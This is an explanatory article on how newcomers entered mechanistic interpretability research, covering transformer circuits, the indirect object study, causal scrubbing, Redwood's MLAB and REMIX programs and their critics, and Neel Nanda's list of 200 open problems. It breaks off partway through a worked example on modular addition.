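# Training programs and open-problem lists as routes into mechanistic interpretability

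## What mechanistic interpretability studies, and how people entered it before 2022

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's weights and internal activations to find out what algorithms the network has learned. The weights are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input on its way to an output. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both exactly, but nobody designed the computation they carry out. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs, but it doesn't provide an explanation of how the finished network produces them.

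From 2022, newcomers could enter this research through a training program (Redwood Research's REMIX, the ARENA course, the mentoring program MATS) or by picking a question from a published list of small open problems. The field grew quickly in the same years. It is harder to say how much of that growth the programs and lists account for, or whether the research that came out of them was good.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes mechanistic work from interpretability research on models simple enough to read directly, such as decision trees, and from research that explains single decisions, for instance by marking the pixels that pushed an image classifier towards "fish". Mechanistic researchers try to explain how a network solves a whole class of problems. As the paper describes it, they break the network into parts, form a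 hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the test fails, they revise either the division into parts or the hypothesis.

### How a transformer computes

A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, predicts what comes next in a text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released openly in 2019 and that appears throughout this literature.

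From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, does a computation and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers added. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction.

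Two kinds of component write to the stream. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. They pass the vector through a set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, and add the result back.

Where an attention head reads from and what it copies are separate matters. To settle where, the head computes a query vector at the current position $i$ and a key vector at each position $j$ up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $A_{ij}$ on that position, and the weights sum to 1. To settle what, the head computes a value vector $v_j$ at each position and writes the weighted mixture

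$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the stream, where $W_O$ is a matrix of learned weights. Heads in the same layer run side by side and their outputs just add up, so a researcher can study them one at a time.

### A worked example: the induction head

Take a text that contains "Neel Nanda" and, some lines later, "Neel" again. A model that never met the name in training can still predict "Nanda". Elhage and colleagues worked out how, in small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLP layers. Two heads cooperate. (Suppose for simplicity that each name is one token.)

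The head in the first layer attends to the previous token, meaning that it puts most of its weight there. At "Nanda", it therefore adds a trace of the previous word, "Neel", to the residual stream. The head in the second layer is the induction head. At the second "Neel", its query matches any key that carries a trace of "Neel", including the key at "Nanda". So the induction head attends to "Nanda", copies that token's identity forward and raises its logit. A one-layer model cannot do this, because no earlier head has written the trace.

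Elhage and colleagues first examined attention patterns on the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter book. Because patterns on one passage prove little, they also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The statistics of English couldn't help the model there, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the earlier copy of the current token. The weights supported the same conclusion. A head that matches and copies tokens should have weight matrices with mostly positive eigenvalues (roughly, each token raises its own score), and all the induction heads were at the extreme of that measure. Some heads are more complicated and match on more than one preceding token. Elhage and colleagues also called their omission of MLP layers a major weakness.

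### Circuits, and the tests researchers apply to them

The two heads form a small circuit, which is a set of connected model components that together carry out one identifiable task. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defined the term for image models. For example, a neuron in such a model that responds to cars draws on earlier neurons for wheels and windows.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a much larger circuit in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports the model's accuracy on such sentences as 79.7%. The circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Some heads copy the right name towards the output, and others suppress the name that occurs twice.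 The task is convenient for research because the right answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score, and researchers can freely swap the names, places and objects.

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input to see whether the model's output depends on it. Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic and later led the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. A researcher asks a model which sport Babe Ruth played, but gives one part of the network the activations it would have had for Michael Jordan. If the answer switches to basketball, that part holds the knowledge of which sport the athlete played.

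Ablation measures what a component does by replacing its contribution with zero, its average or a random sample. In a 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that an image model without its detector for right-facing heads and necks misclassified animals that faced right.

Faithfulness is how closely a proposed circuit or explanation reproduces what the full model does. A researcher can test this by ablating everything outside the 26 heads and checking whether GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" over "John" by about the same margin. Wang and colleagues also tested for completeness (the circuit omits nothing that the model uses for the task) and minimality (it includes nothing unnecessary). The results supported their explanation but also showed gaps in it. Redwood Research, where most of them worked, developed a more demanding test of explanations called causal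 scrubbing.

All this assumes that the parts of a network are worth describing individually, but single neurons often are not. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, one weight represents 25 connections between meanings. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. In Nanda's rough illustration, a list of 10,000 activations might hold millions of concepts.

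Researchers try to undo that compression with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many. They hope that each feature will be interpretable. For example, a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small might turn 768 numbers that mean little individually into 30 active features out of 25,000, one of which might respond only to dates. Nanda expected such tools to recover only noisy, partial approximations of the full list of a model's concepts.

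### Why beginners could take part

Much of this work needs only a small model that someone else has already trained. Nanda made this case to newcomers in *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide that points readers to his list of 200 open problems. He wrote that people who know the basics should be able to run simple experiments on small models within minutes. Models up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, about 300 million parameters, fit in a free notebook on Colab, Google's browser-based coding service. For people who needed more than the free notebook, he weakly recommended a paid service at $8 a month. The work gets harder with training or fine-tuning, and with models too big for one graphics card (GPU), which he told beginners to avoid.

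Because the experiments were so short, he saw no sharp boundary between reading a paper and doing research, since a reader could load the model and check the main claims right away. Newcomers also had little to catch up on, as he described the existing papers as "not that many" and said that few people were making teaching materials. He wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for a weekend hackathon. In it, he thought participants could make progress on a problem in two days by adapting code from a demonstration notebook, though he added that the bar for entry was "still far from zero".

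Papers from 2026 give a rough idea of how much compute this work takes, although they report finished research and not first projects. For *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026), a typical small GPT-2-style model trained within a few hours on one data-centre GPU, and the later patching experiments took much less compute. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) lists about 30 GPU-hours for its main experiments, including 18 for activation patching. The full results table of *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) took roughly 50 GPU-hours on a single workstation card, and its GPT-2 runs used less than 8 GiB of memory, which ordinary gaming cards have.

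At an assumed rental price of $1 to $3 per GPU-hour, 30 to 50 GPU-hours cost $30 to $150. Abandoned attempts presumably add to that cost, and the 50-hour figure excludes training the sparse autoencoders and similar tools that the project started from.

Time is the larger requirement. Nanda suggested that a beginner pick five problems, try each for a day or two and continue with their favourite. In *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, he writes that a mentored project ending in a paper usually takes several months of full-time work. Sound conclusions are also hard to reach, even when experiments are cheap. The most common mistake he saw among junior researchers was giving an elaborate explanation for behaviour that had a simple one.

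### Ways in before 2022

Few people held paid jobs in this research. In his talk, Olah names four colleagues on OpenAI's Clarity team, the group behind the early work on circuits, and mentions several friends at other organisations. Anthropic, founded in 2021, built a second group, which published the work on induction heads. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said the whole field was probably a handful of people around 2020.

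People outside the laboratories could join an open collaboration. In 2020 Distill, an online machine-learning journal, began a "thread" of short articles on circuits, run through a public channel on the messaging service Slack. Anyone could propose an article, and the earlier authors decided what to include. Newcomers unsure where to start could ask in the channel for a small project. Most of the work was on InceptionV1, whose roughly 10,000 neurons seemed few enough for a group to get through. Olah estimated that he and his collaborators understood about 3,000 of them quite well. He also posed open questions for others to take up, such as why some neurons respond to several unrelated things and how circuits develop during training.

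He also said the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 active participants and about 10 researchers with circuits projects. Joining a Slack channel takes little effort, so some members surely never meant to do research. Still, about one member in thirty had a project, which suggests that few readers became researchers through an open invitation alone.

Everyone else taught themselves. They had the Distill articles and some open-source code, but these dealt with image models. Elhage and colleagues knew of no comparable project for transformers when they published their framework, with accompanying videos, in December 2021. Nanda started with Olah's published work on image models, and Olah later became his manager at Anthropic. People who studied alone had few exercises and, unless they knew someone in the field, nobody to tell them when an attractive explanation was wrong.

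### The routes that followed

From 2022, organisers began to offer the skills training, supervision and research questions that self-taught newcomers had lacked. In bootcamps and courses such as REMIX and ARENA, participants build a transformer, run patching experiments and compare their code with worked solutions. In mentored research programs such as MATS, trainees work on a real project and check in every week with a more experienced researcher, who can see when the project is not working. Nanda considers pressing his MATS trainees to change direction one of the most valuable things he does for them. Problem lists supply research questions, which are most useful to people who can already run experiments but cannot yet judge which ones are worth running. Newcomers could combine these routes, and Nanda's first guide encouraged them to. It starts with coding tutorials by Callum McDougall,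 whose exercises also feature in ARENA, and then offers the list of 200 problems as a source of first projects.

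## Redwood Research's bootcamp and the REMIX experiment, 2022 to 2023

Redwood Research, a non-profit that started in 2021, works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. In 2022 it ran a machine-learning bootcamp twice. The following winter it invited people with no experience in interpretability to Berkeley, taught them its methods for a week, and then had them do research.

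### The bootcamp

The first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) ran for three weeks in January 2022. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit that runs the LessWrong forum, expected to invite about 20 people and covered all their expenses. They wanted students, young professionals and some people already working on alignment who needed to brush up on machine learning. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, a co-founder of the coding school App Academy, and engineers from alignment organisations taught it.

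In the end 28 people took part. Redwood Research planned about 40 places for the second run, in August 2022, and reported that several people from the first run were by then working full-time on alignment. Participants programmed in pairs and followed a prepared curriculum on general machine-learning engineering, with interpretability as one of several topics.

Participants in the second run of the bootcamp gave an average of 9.2 out of 10 when Redwood asked how likely they were to recommend it to a friend or colleague. That is a high score for teaching, but it is little evidence of what they would have learned or done without the course.

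Redwood Research has no plans to run its MLAB bootcamp a third time, but it shares the curriculum on request. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub ran a two-week version in Britain for people who knew Python and basic linear algebra but no machine learning, and ARENA also grew out of MLAB's material.

### The study of indirect object identification

The later program, REMIX, built on research Redwood did in 2022. The best-known part is Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They generated sentences from 15 templates, filled in with random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. It averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3% of sentences.

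They introduced path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, to find the circuit. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything downstream, so it mixes the head's direct effect on the answer with effects that pass through other heads. Path patching changes the output only along a chosen route, such as directly from the head to the logits. The replacement activations came from sentences with three unrelated names, where no name is the obvious answer.

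The team started at the output and worked backwards. By patching the direct route to the logits, they found three heads in layers 9 and 10 whose removal hurt the answer most. At the end of the sentence, these heads attend mainly to "Mary". To check that they copy names in general, the team passed other names through their weights. More than 95% of the time, the input name was among the top five output tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called the three heads name mover heads.

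Path patching into the name movers' queries led to four earlier heads that explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". These S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from the first one. They depend on heads that detect the repetition. Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" back to the first, while induction heads, working with previous token heads, detect the same repetition by another route. These heads mostly pass on the position of the first "John", like a pointer in programming, and the name itself matters less.

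Two more classes of head were surprising. Negative name movers push the right answer down, perhaps to limit the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The team found the last class, backup name movers, when they knocked out all the name movers at once to check for heads they had missed. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads had taken over. The team guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Because backup heads exist, a researcher who removes a component and sees little change can't conclude that the component was doing little.

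The circuit did well on the simplest test, faithfulness. With everything else in the attention layers ablated, it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. It did less well on the completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks that their logit differences stay close. They stayed close when the team removed heads at random or one class at a time. But when the team searched for the most damaging combinations, the gap reached 3.09, almost as large as the logit difference the circuit was meant to explain. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads was at least as faithful as the full circuit, so the team could not use faithfulness alone to tell which account was better.

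Wang and colleagues also used their findings to try to make the model fail. If it finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" instead caused almost no errors. They admitted that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit. Their analysis also left out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

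The indirect object paper's first three authors were Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and Arthur Conmy. Their co-authors were Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) lists Variengien's work on that later project as part of an internship at Redwood. The indirect object paper gives no career stage for Wang or Conmy. The paper is some evidence that junior researchers can do work of this kind when a professor is on the team, but it doesn't show that they can do it alone.

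The study continued to influence later work. *The Same But Different* (2024) described path patching as the most standard and widely accepted technique in the subfield, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still used the task as a test case. The circuit is now so well known that language models can describe it from memory. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 correctly outlines the roles of the name movers and S-inhibition heads but wrongly credits Anthropic with the discovery. An AI agent that appears to find this circuit may therefore be recalling it from its training data.

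### Causal scrubbing

The tests in that study took a lot of judgement, and the team had built them around one circuit. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), by eight Redwood Research researchers, offered a general procedure for testing almost any explanation of this kind.

The researcher first writes the explanation down as a graph. Each node is something the network supposedly works out, such as whether a name is a repeat, and an arrow from one node to another means the second depends on the first. The researcher then matches each node to a part of the real network and assumes that any unmatched part is irrelevant to the behaviour.

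A graph like this implies that many activations are interchangeable. If a head's output matters only because it encodes whether a name is a repeat, then its outputs on two sentences should be interchangeable whenever the name is a repeat in both or in neither. If a head is irrelevant, its outputs on any two sentences should be interchangeable.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows, all in the same run. It starts at the output and works back:

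1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. Look at the parts of the network that feed the output. For each one that matters under the hypothesis, draw a new input that gives the same value at the matching node of the graph.
3. For the parts that don't matter, take activations from a randomly chosen input.
4. Treat each input drawn in step 2 as the new reference for its part of the network, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one level further back, until the network's own input is reached.
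5. Compute forward from this mixture of activations and record the loss, which measures how bad the prediction is.

The average loss over many runs gives the score:

$$\text{fraction of loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss of the untouched model, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is its loss against shuffled answers. A score of 100% means the swaps did not raise the loss, and 0% means the scrubbed model's loss is as high as $L_{\text{random}}$.

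Suppose a network reads three numbers and should answer "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the two results. Component C also feeds D, but under the hypothesis neither C nor the third number plays any role.

Suppose the reference input is (5, 1, 7), where the answer is "yes". For D, the procedure draws another input with the answer "yes", say (2, 6, 4). On that input, A's check fails and B's succeeds. So A gets a new input whose first number also fails, say (1, 8, 9), and B gets one whose second number passes, say (7, 5, 2). Under the hypothesis, A uses only the first number, so it keeps the 1 and takes its other two numbers from a random input. B keeps the 5 and takes the rest from another random input. C runs on a third random input. D now combines activations from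 five inputs, none of which is the reference. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still answer "yes".

Suppose the loss is 0.10 for the untouched network, 0.70 with shuffled answers and 0.25 after scrubbing. The hypothesis recovers (0.70 − 0.25) / (0.70 − 0.10), or 75%, so it is missing something. Perhaps A also responds to the third number, so that random values there spoil its output. The researcher adds an arrow from the third number to A and runs the test again. If the loss is now 0.13, the score is 95%.

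Earlier studies usually set a component's activation to zero or to its average. The Redwood team objected that such values may never occur in normal use, so the network's performance can change for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. An activation from another real input is a normal value for that component and carries no information about the current answer.

The team tried the method on two small models. The first judges whether a string of parentheses balances. Versions of Redwood's explanation of it recovered between 72% and 88% of the loss. The most detailed version scored lowest because a more detailed explanation allows more swaps. The second was a two-layer model with induction heads. The simple two-head account of induction recovered only 35%, a low score given that induction heads were the best-understood circuit in language models at the time. The team raised this to 86% with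 several changes, including one that let the head match on three consecutive tokens instead of one.

### A test for beginners' results

Causal scrubbing can reject an explanation but can't confirm one. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which of them a component detects. It can also overrate an incomplete explanation. For example, an account of the indirect object circuit that ignored the negative name movers might score too well, because scrubbing would remove their harmful effect on the answer. A vague explanation also passes more easily than a precise one because it permits fewer swaps.

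Redwood still thought the test made a large program possible. Redwood wrote in its October 2022 announcement of REMIX that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had been a big bottleneck on spreading interpretability work across many people. A reviewer had to understand both the behaviour and the proposed explanation in depth to judge a result. With dozens of beginners producing results at once, experienced reviewers would run out of time, and Redwood expected that much of the work would be unreliable.

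Causal scrubbing could automate some of the reviewing. Once a participant had written an explanation as a graph, software could derive the tests from it. Many wrong ideas would fail before anyone senior looked at them, and reviewers could concentrate on the rest. Participants were free to explore with any technique they liked, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted to internal review. The method's weak point was that someone still had to judge the score, for example by deciding whether recovering 60% of the loss was good.

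### REMIX

REMIX stands for Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment. Redwood wanted many more explanations like the one for indirect objects, partly to learn whether different models do the same thing in similar ways and partly to help automate the search for explanations. It also hoped to find people to hire, and to practise running a large collaborative project in case alignment research ever needed one. Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably justify the cost, but he saw strong reasons to doubt this. He said Redwood went ahead partly because the program would also train people and provide experience with large projects.

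Applicants needed basic Python, some experience with a numerical or machine-learning library, and linear algebra, but did not need to have studied interpretability. Redwood especially wanted people who had done empirical science in any field, including economics and biology, because the work is largely thinking up explanations and designing experiments to tell them apart. Applicants filled in a form, took a programming test and had an interview. Anyone who did not know the transformer architecture first had to work through preparatory material and build a transformer.

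Participants came for at least a month, mostly in December 2022 or January 2023. Redwood paid them for their time and covered travel and housing. The first week followed MLAB's format:

- **Monday:** use Redwood's software to read and alter a network's activations.
- **Tuesday:** replicate results on induction heads in a small model.
- **Wednesday:** test explanations of those heads with causal scrubbing.
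- **Thursday:** replicate the results on the parentheses model.
- **Friday:** replicate part of the indirect object study.

After that, participants worked in small groups, probably on GPT-2 small, and read and criticised one another's findings. Redwood's staff directed the research by default, so participants did not have to bring a research plan. Some participants would arrive early, stay for about two months and lead teams. The program relied heavily on these few team leaders, who might have had only a few weeks' more practice than the people asking them for advice.

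Redwood expected to accept 30 to 50 people. Critics of the program later gave the same range, and there seems to be no public count of how many people attended.

### What came out of it

At least two papers credit REMIX directly. In one, Hanna and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. Michael Hanna, of the University of Amsterdam, and Ollie Liu, of the University of Southern California, did the work as part of REMIX. Variengien was the third author.

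The model does well at this. The total probability it gives to valid years exceeds the total for invalid ones by an average of 81.7 percentage points. To find the circuit, the team used path patching with a second set of sentences in which the war began in a year ending in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the model's resulting errors show how much that component mattered. The last four MLP layers mattered most. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers raise the probability of later years. The indirect object study had not examined MLP layers, so this project filled in some of what it had left out.

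The circuit kept 89.5% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received the misleading 01 sentences. In the reverse experiment, with misleading input to the circuit and correct input everywhere else, the model gave more probability to invalid years than to valid ones. This is fairly strong evidence that these components account for most of the model's performance on this task. However, the range of sentences was narrow, because all of them followed one template and the team had to leave out years that GPT-2 reads as a single token.

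The second paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), presents an algorithm called ACDC. Given a dataset and a measure of performance, it searches for the connections that matter, though a person still has to work out what each part does. In the acknowledgements, Conmy and his co-authors write that the work would not have been possible without Redwood's support through REMIX, and they thank Oliver Hayman for an earlier prototype that he worked on during the program. Redwood had listed automation among its aims, and ACDC came close to what it had hoped for.

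Redwood's interpretability work from this period can't all be assumed to have come out of REMIX. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) came from Redwood in the same months and on the same subject, but its acknowledgements name individual colleagues and not the program. REMIX may also have led to projects that nobody published, which acknowledgements would miss. Both papers that credit REMIX had a coauthor from the indirect object study. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the idea that newcomers got furthest when they worked with someone who had already done such a project.

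### Doubts about the research

In the announcement, Shlegeris had set out the case against the research. He called it "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about searching where the light is best. Redwood had deliberately chosen behaviours that looked easy to explain, such as indirect objects, where the model follows a simple rule. He suspected that these were exceptions. He thought most of what language models do was probably more like choosing between "is" and "was", where Redwood's early results pointed to a huge number of small effects rather than a tidy circuit.

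He still found new examples useful, but thought it plausible that they would become less useful after about ten more projects. REMIX could have reached that number in a single winter, since 30 to 50 people in groups of three or four would have run roughly 8 to 17 projects at once.

Confidence fell further once Redwood began using its own test. A *Causal Scrubbing* co-author later commented that the team started to realise in about November 2022 that its explanations were substantially incomplete. This was after the announcement and before most participants were due to arrive. The indirect object circuit was one disappointment. When one of its discoverers ran causal scrubbing on it, the scrubbed model kept about 50% of the logit difference, and a stricter version that also fixed the connections between heads kept about 22%. Results varied widely from sentence to sentence. The original test,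 which used averages instead of resampled activations, had given 87%.

At the time, the author who described the November results considered the gaps a serious problem. Most participants therefore joined a line of research that at least one of its researchers had begun to doubt.

The test's scores also turned out to be hard to interpret. The same author said his biggest regret was having thought he knew what they meant. A score of 95% would have reassured him, but a score of 20% or 50% might mean either that an explanation was basically wrong or that it was mostly right and left out many minor factors. This was a particular problem for REMIX because the plan for reviewing beginners' work relied on the scores.

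### The 2023 critique and Redwood's replies

In March 2023, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum. They drew partly on conversations with current and former staff and showed Redwood a draft before publishing. By their count, Redwood had received about $21 million in grants, about $14 million for its own operations and the rest for a shared office it ran. They admired the indirect object study but found the total output underwhelming for the money.

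REMIX was one of their main examples of Redwood growing too early. They argued that Redwood had few senior machine-learning researchers but had brought in dozens of junior people to apply methods that were still new. From their conversations, they concluded that many of the projects had lacked adequate mentoring and had failed in ways that someone experienced could have predicted. They also understood that Redwood did not plan to continue this line of research for more than another six months, and they asked whether the program was then justified even on optimistic assumptions.

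In a follow-up comment, the critics estimated that as much as 25–30% of Redwood's spending had gone into scaling up projects, including REMIX, before Redwood had a clear research agenda that it was confident in. They didn't explain how they reached this estimate. Applied to the $14 million in grants, it would come to between $3.5 million and $4.2 million, but Redwood may not have spent all of that money by then, and the figure can't be used as the cost of REMIX because REMIX was only one of the projects. The critics acknowledged that fast growth had been easier to defend before November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a major source of funding.

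Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, agreed with the central charge. He called growing too quickly Redwood's most important error, and an unforced one. Two people at Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, had warned him about it several times. He had thought that the field was confusing for everyone, and that waiting for a very clear agenda before growing would slow Redwood's learning and give fewer people a chance to contribute. He now thought this was wrong. He added that rapid growth had strained inexperienced managers, and that some people at Redwood had had a bad time as a result.

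Thomas disagreed about the research. He considered causal scrubbing Redwood's most significant output so far, and substantially more important than the indirect object study. Steinhardt, who had advised Redwood, worried that the critics' way of judging output would make any ambitious research program look bad in its early years, since failures always seem obvious afterwards. He was mainly defending an earlier project on making models robust. His point carries less weight for REMIX, where critics complained about too little supervision as well as about results.

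The training may have worked better than the research. A commenter from ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, said that MLAB, REMIX and Redwood's other contacts with newcomers had been the group's largest single source of hires, supplying three employees and two people on work trials. The commenter, who disclosed being socially close to Redwood, also called MLAB the best teaching they had experienced. The figures don't separate REMIX from MLAB, and some of the hires might have found similar jobs anyway, but they do show people moving into safety work, which was one of Redwood's goals for the programs.

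### Redwood's later view

Redwood gave up interpretability research a few months after the causal scrubbing experiments. In a later review posted under *Causal Scrubbing*, Shlegeris said he was glad it had. He still thought the method was the most reasonable way to measure how much an explanation explains, but saw its main contribution as the negative result that existing explanations were poor. He wished Redwood had "never bothered with trying to produce faithful explanations", or with interpretability at all.

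He also thought that few other researchers had accepted this. The method is tedious to implement and tends to make a researcher's explanation look bad, so people have little reason to use it. He advised researchers who work with a model's internals to stop trying to measure faithfulness and to judge their techniques by whether they help with a practical task.

Another commenter agreed with much of this but thought Shlegeris understated how well causal scrubbing worked. People had used it on very small models with reasonable success, and when the commenter checked a published explanation of how a toy model does modular arithmetic, the explanation held up well. Shlegeris's pessimism was about larger models. He believed nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of anything outside toy models, and he expected nobody would.

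## The list of 200 open problems and what became of it, from December 2022

In December 2022, Neel Nanda began publishing *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list of research questions that anyone could work on from home, with no application or deadline. Participants were then arriving in Berkeley for REMIX, which took only people whom Redwood had accepted and who could stay for at least a month. Nanda provided free software and small practice models to go with the list, but he couldn't provide most readers with a mentor.

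### How Nanda built the list

Nanda thought the field was so young that people with little experience could still find new results, and he wrote the list to show them where to look. He picked problems that newcomers could most easily make progress on, and warned that the list left out many important directions because they were less concrete. Jess Smith inspired the list and helped write a rough first draft.

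The series has eleven posts. Nanda put his starter guide first, followed by an introduction and one post for each of nine research areas. Each of the nine explains why the area matters, gives practical advice and links, and then sets out the problems. He marked his favourites and gave every problem a grade:

- **A:** a good first problem, which should take a few days to two weeks once the reader has the basic skills.
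- **B:** within a beginner's reach, but likely to take at least several weeks.
- **C:** harder or vaguer. It could fill an internship of two to three months, and he advised against starting with one.
- **D:** an ambitious but rough idea. The reader has to work out what the project is before starting it.

He called the grades rough guesses, especially the time estimates.

One A problem is to find neurons that separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "bat" the animal and "bat" the sports equipment. A B problem is to find the circuit a model uses to continue "The Acrobatic Circus Group (ACG) and the Ringmaster Friendship Union (" with "RFU". A C problem on memorisation reads, in the Coda version of the list, "Sometimes GPT knows phone numbers. How?" Language models improve smoothly as they get bigger, and one D problem is to find evidence for or against the idea that each model really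 learns in many tiny jumps that average out to a smooth curve.

Jay Bailey copied the problems into a *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* so that people could sort them by difficulty, find collaborators and avoid repeating one another's work. A contributor called Kunvar then made a version with filters in Coda, an online document service. It has 339 rows because each variant of a problem gets its own row. For example, four rows cover the question of how attention-only models with three or four layers differ from those with two.

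*Card View for COP*, a page of the Coda document, gives the totals for the nine areas. The totals for each grade below come from a count of the rows. Where Nanda gave a range, such as B to C, the Coda version has a single grade.

| Area | Problems | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuits in the wild | 38 | 5 | 20 | 13 | 0 |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
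| Superposition | 45 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 4 |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | 23 | 8 | 1 |
| Techniques and tooling | 59 | 10 | 33 | 14 | 2 |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Learned features | 63 | 25 | 32 | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **339** | **64** | **169** | **91** | **15** |

Half the problems are B problems, and fewer than one in five are A problems. At two weeks each, the A problems would take one person about two and a half years. Many of them are in learned features, where a beginner can start by browsing neurons on a website. Image models and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards) have no A problems.

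The techniques area is large because, as Nanda wrote in its post in the *200 COP in MI* series, the field had no established toolkit or standard of evidence. Redwood had given much the same reason for developing causal scrubbing. Several of Nanda's problems involve finding cases where a standard method gives the wrong answer, including one about causal scrubbing.

### Software and practice models

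TransformerLens, originally called EasyTransformer, is a Python library that Nanda wrote. It loads GPT-style models and lets the user access their activations, so a beginner can do activation patching in a few lines of code.

The website Neuroscope shows the text passages that most activate each neuron in several language models. If the passages suggest that a neuron responds to numbers describing groups of people, readers can test this by typing their own sentences into an interactive version. Testing matters because the top passages can mislead. A neuron may appear to have one meaning on web text and another on Python code, and two of the problems involve reproducing this illusion. In a 2023 talk, Nanda said that OpenAI had just released something better than Neuroscope and that his audience should probably use that instead.

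Nanda also released toy language models with one to four layers. Some have only attention heads, and others also have MLP layers. The MLP layers use either GELU, a standard activation function, or SoLU, which Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Nanda hoped that findings in these models would carry over to large ones, as findings about induction heads had.

### A worked example: addition modulo 113

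Nanda called the algorithmic problems interpretability on easy mode because the network is tiny and has a single task, and the researcher knows the right answer to every input. He based these problems on his own study of a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. The inputs run from 0 to 112, and if the sum reaches 113 or more, 113 is subtracted from it. For example, 70 + 60 gives 130 − 113 = 17.

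Nanda trained the network on about a third of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it memorised those pairs and failed on the rest. After much more training on the same pairs, it quite suddenly became good at pairs it had never seen, which researchers call grokking. To find out what the network had learned, he examined the vectors that represent the input numbers and found that they consisted of a few sine and cosine waves. In effect, the network was placing each number on a circle and adding angles.

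It does this in three steps. First, it represents each input $a$ by $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. These two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. When $k = 1$, adding 1 to $a$ moves the point 1/113 of the way round.

Next, it combines the two inputs with the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

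$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

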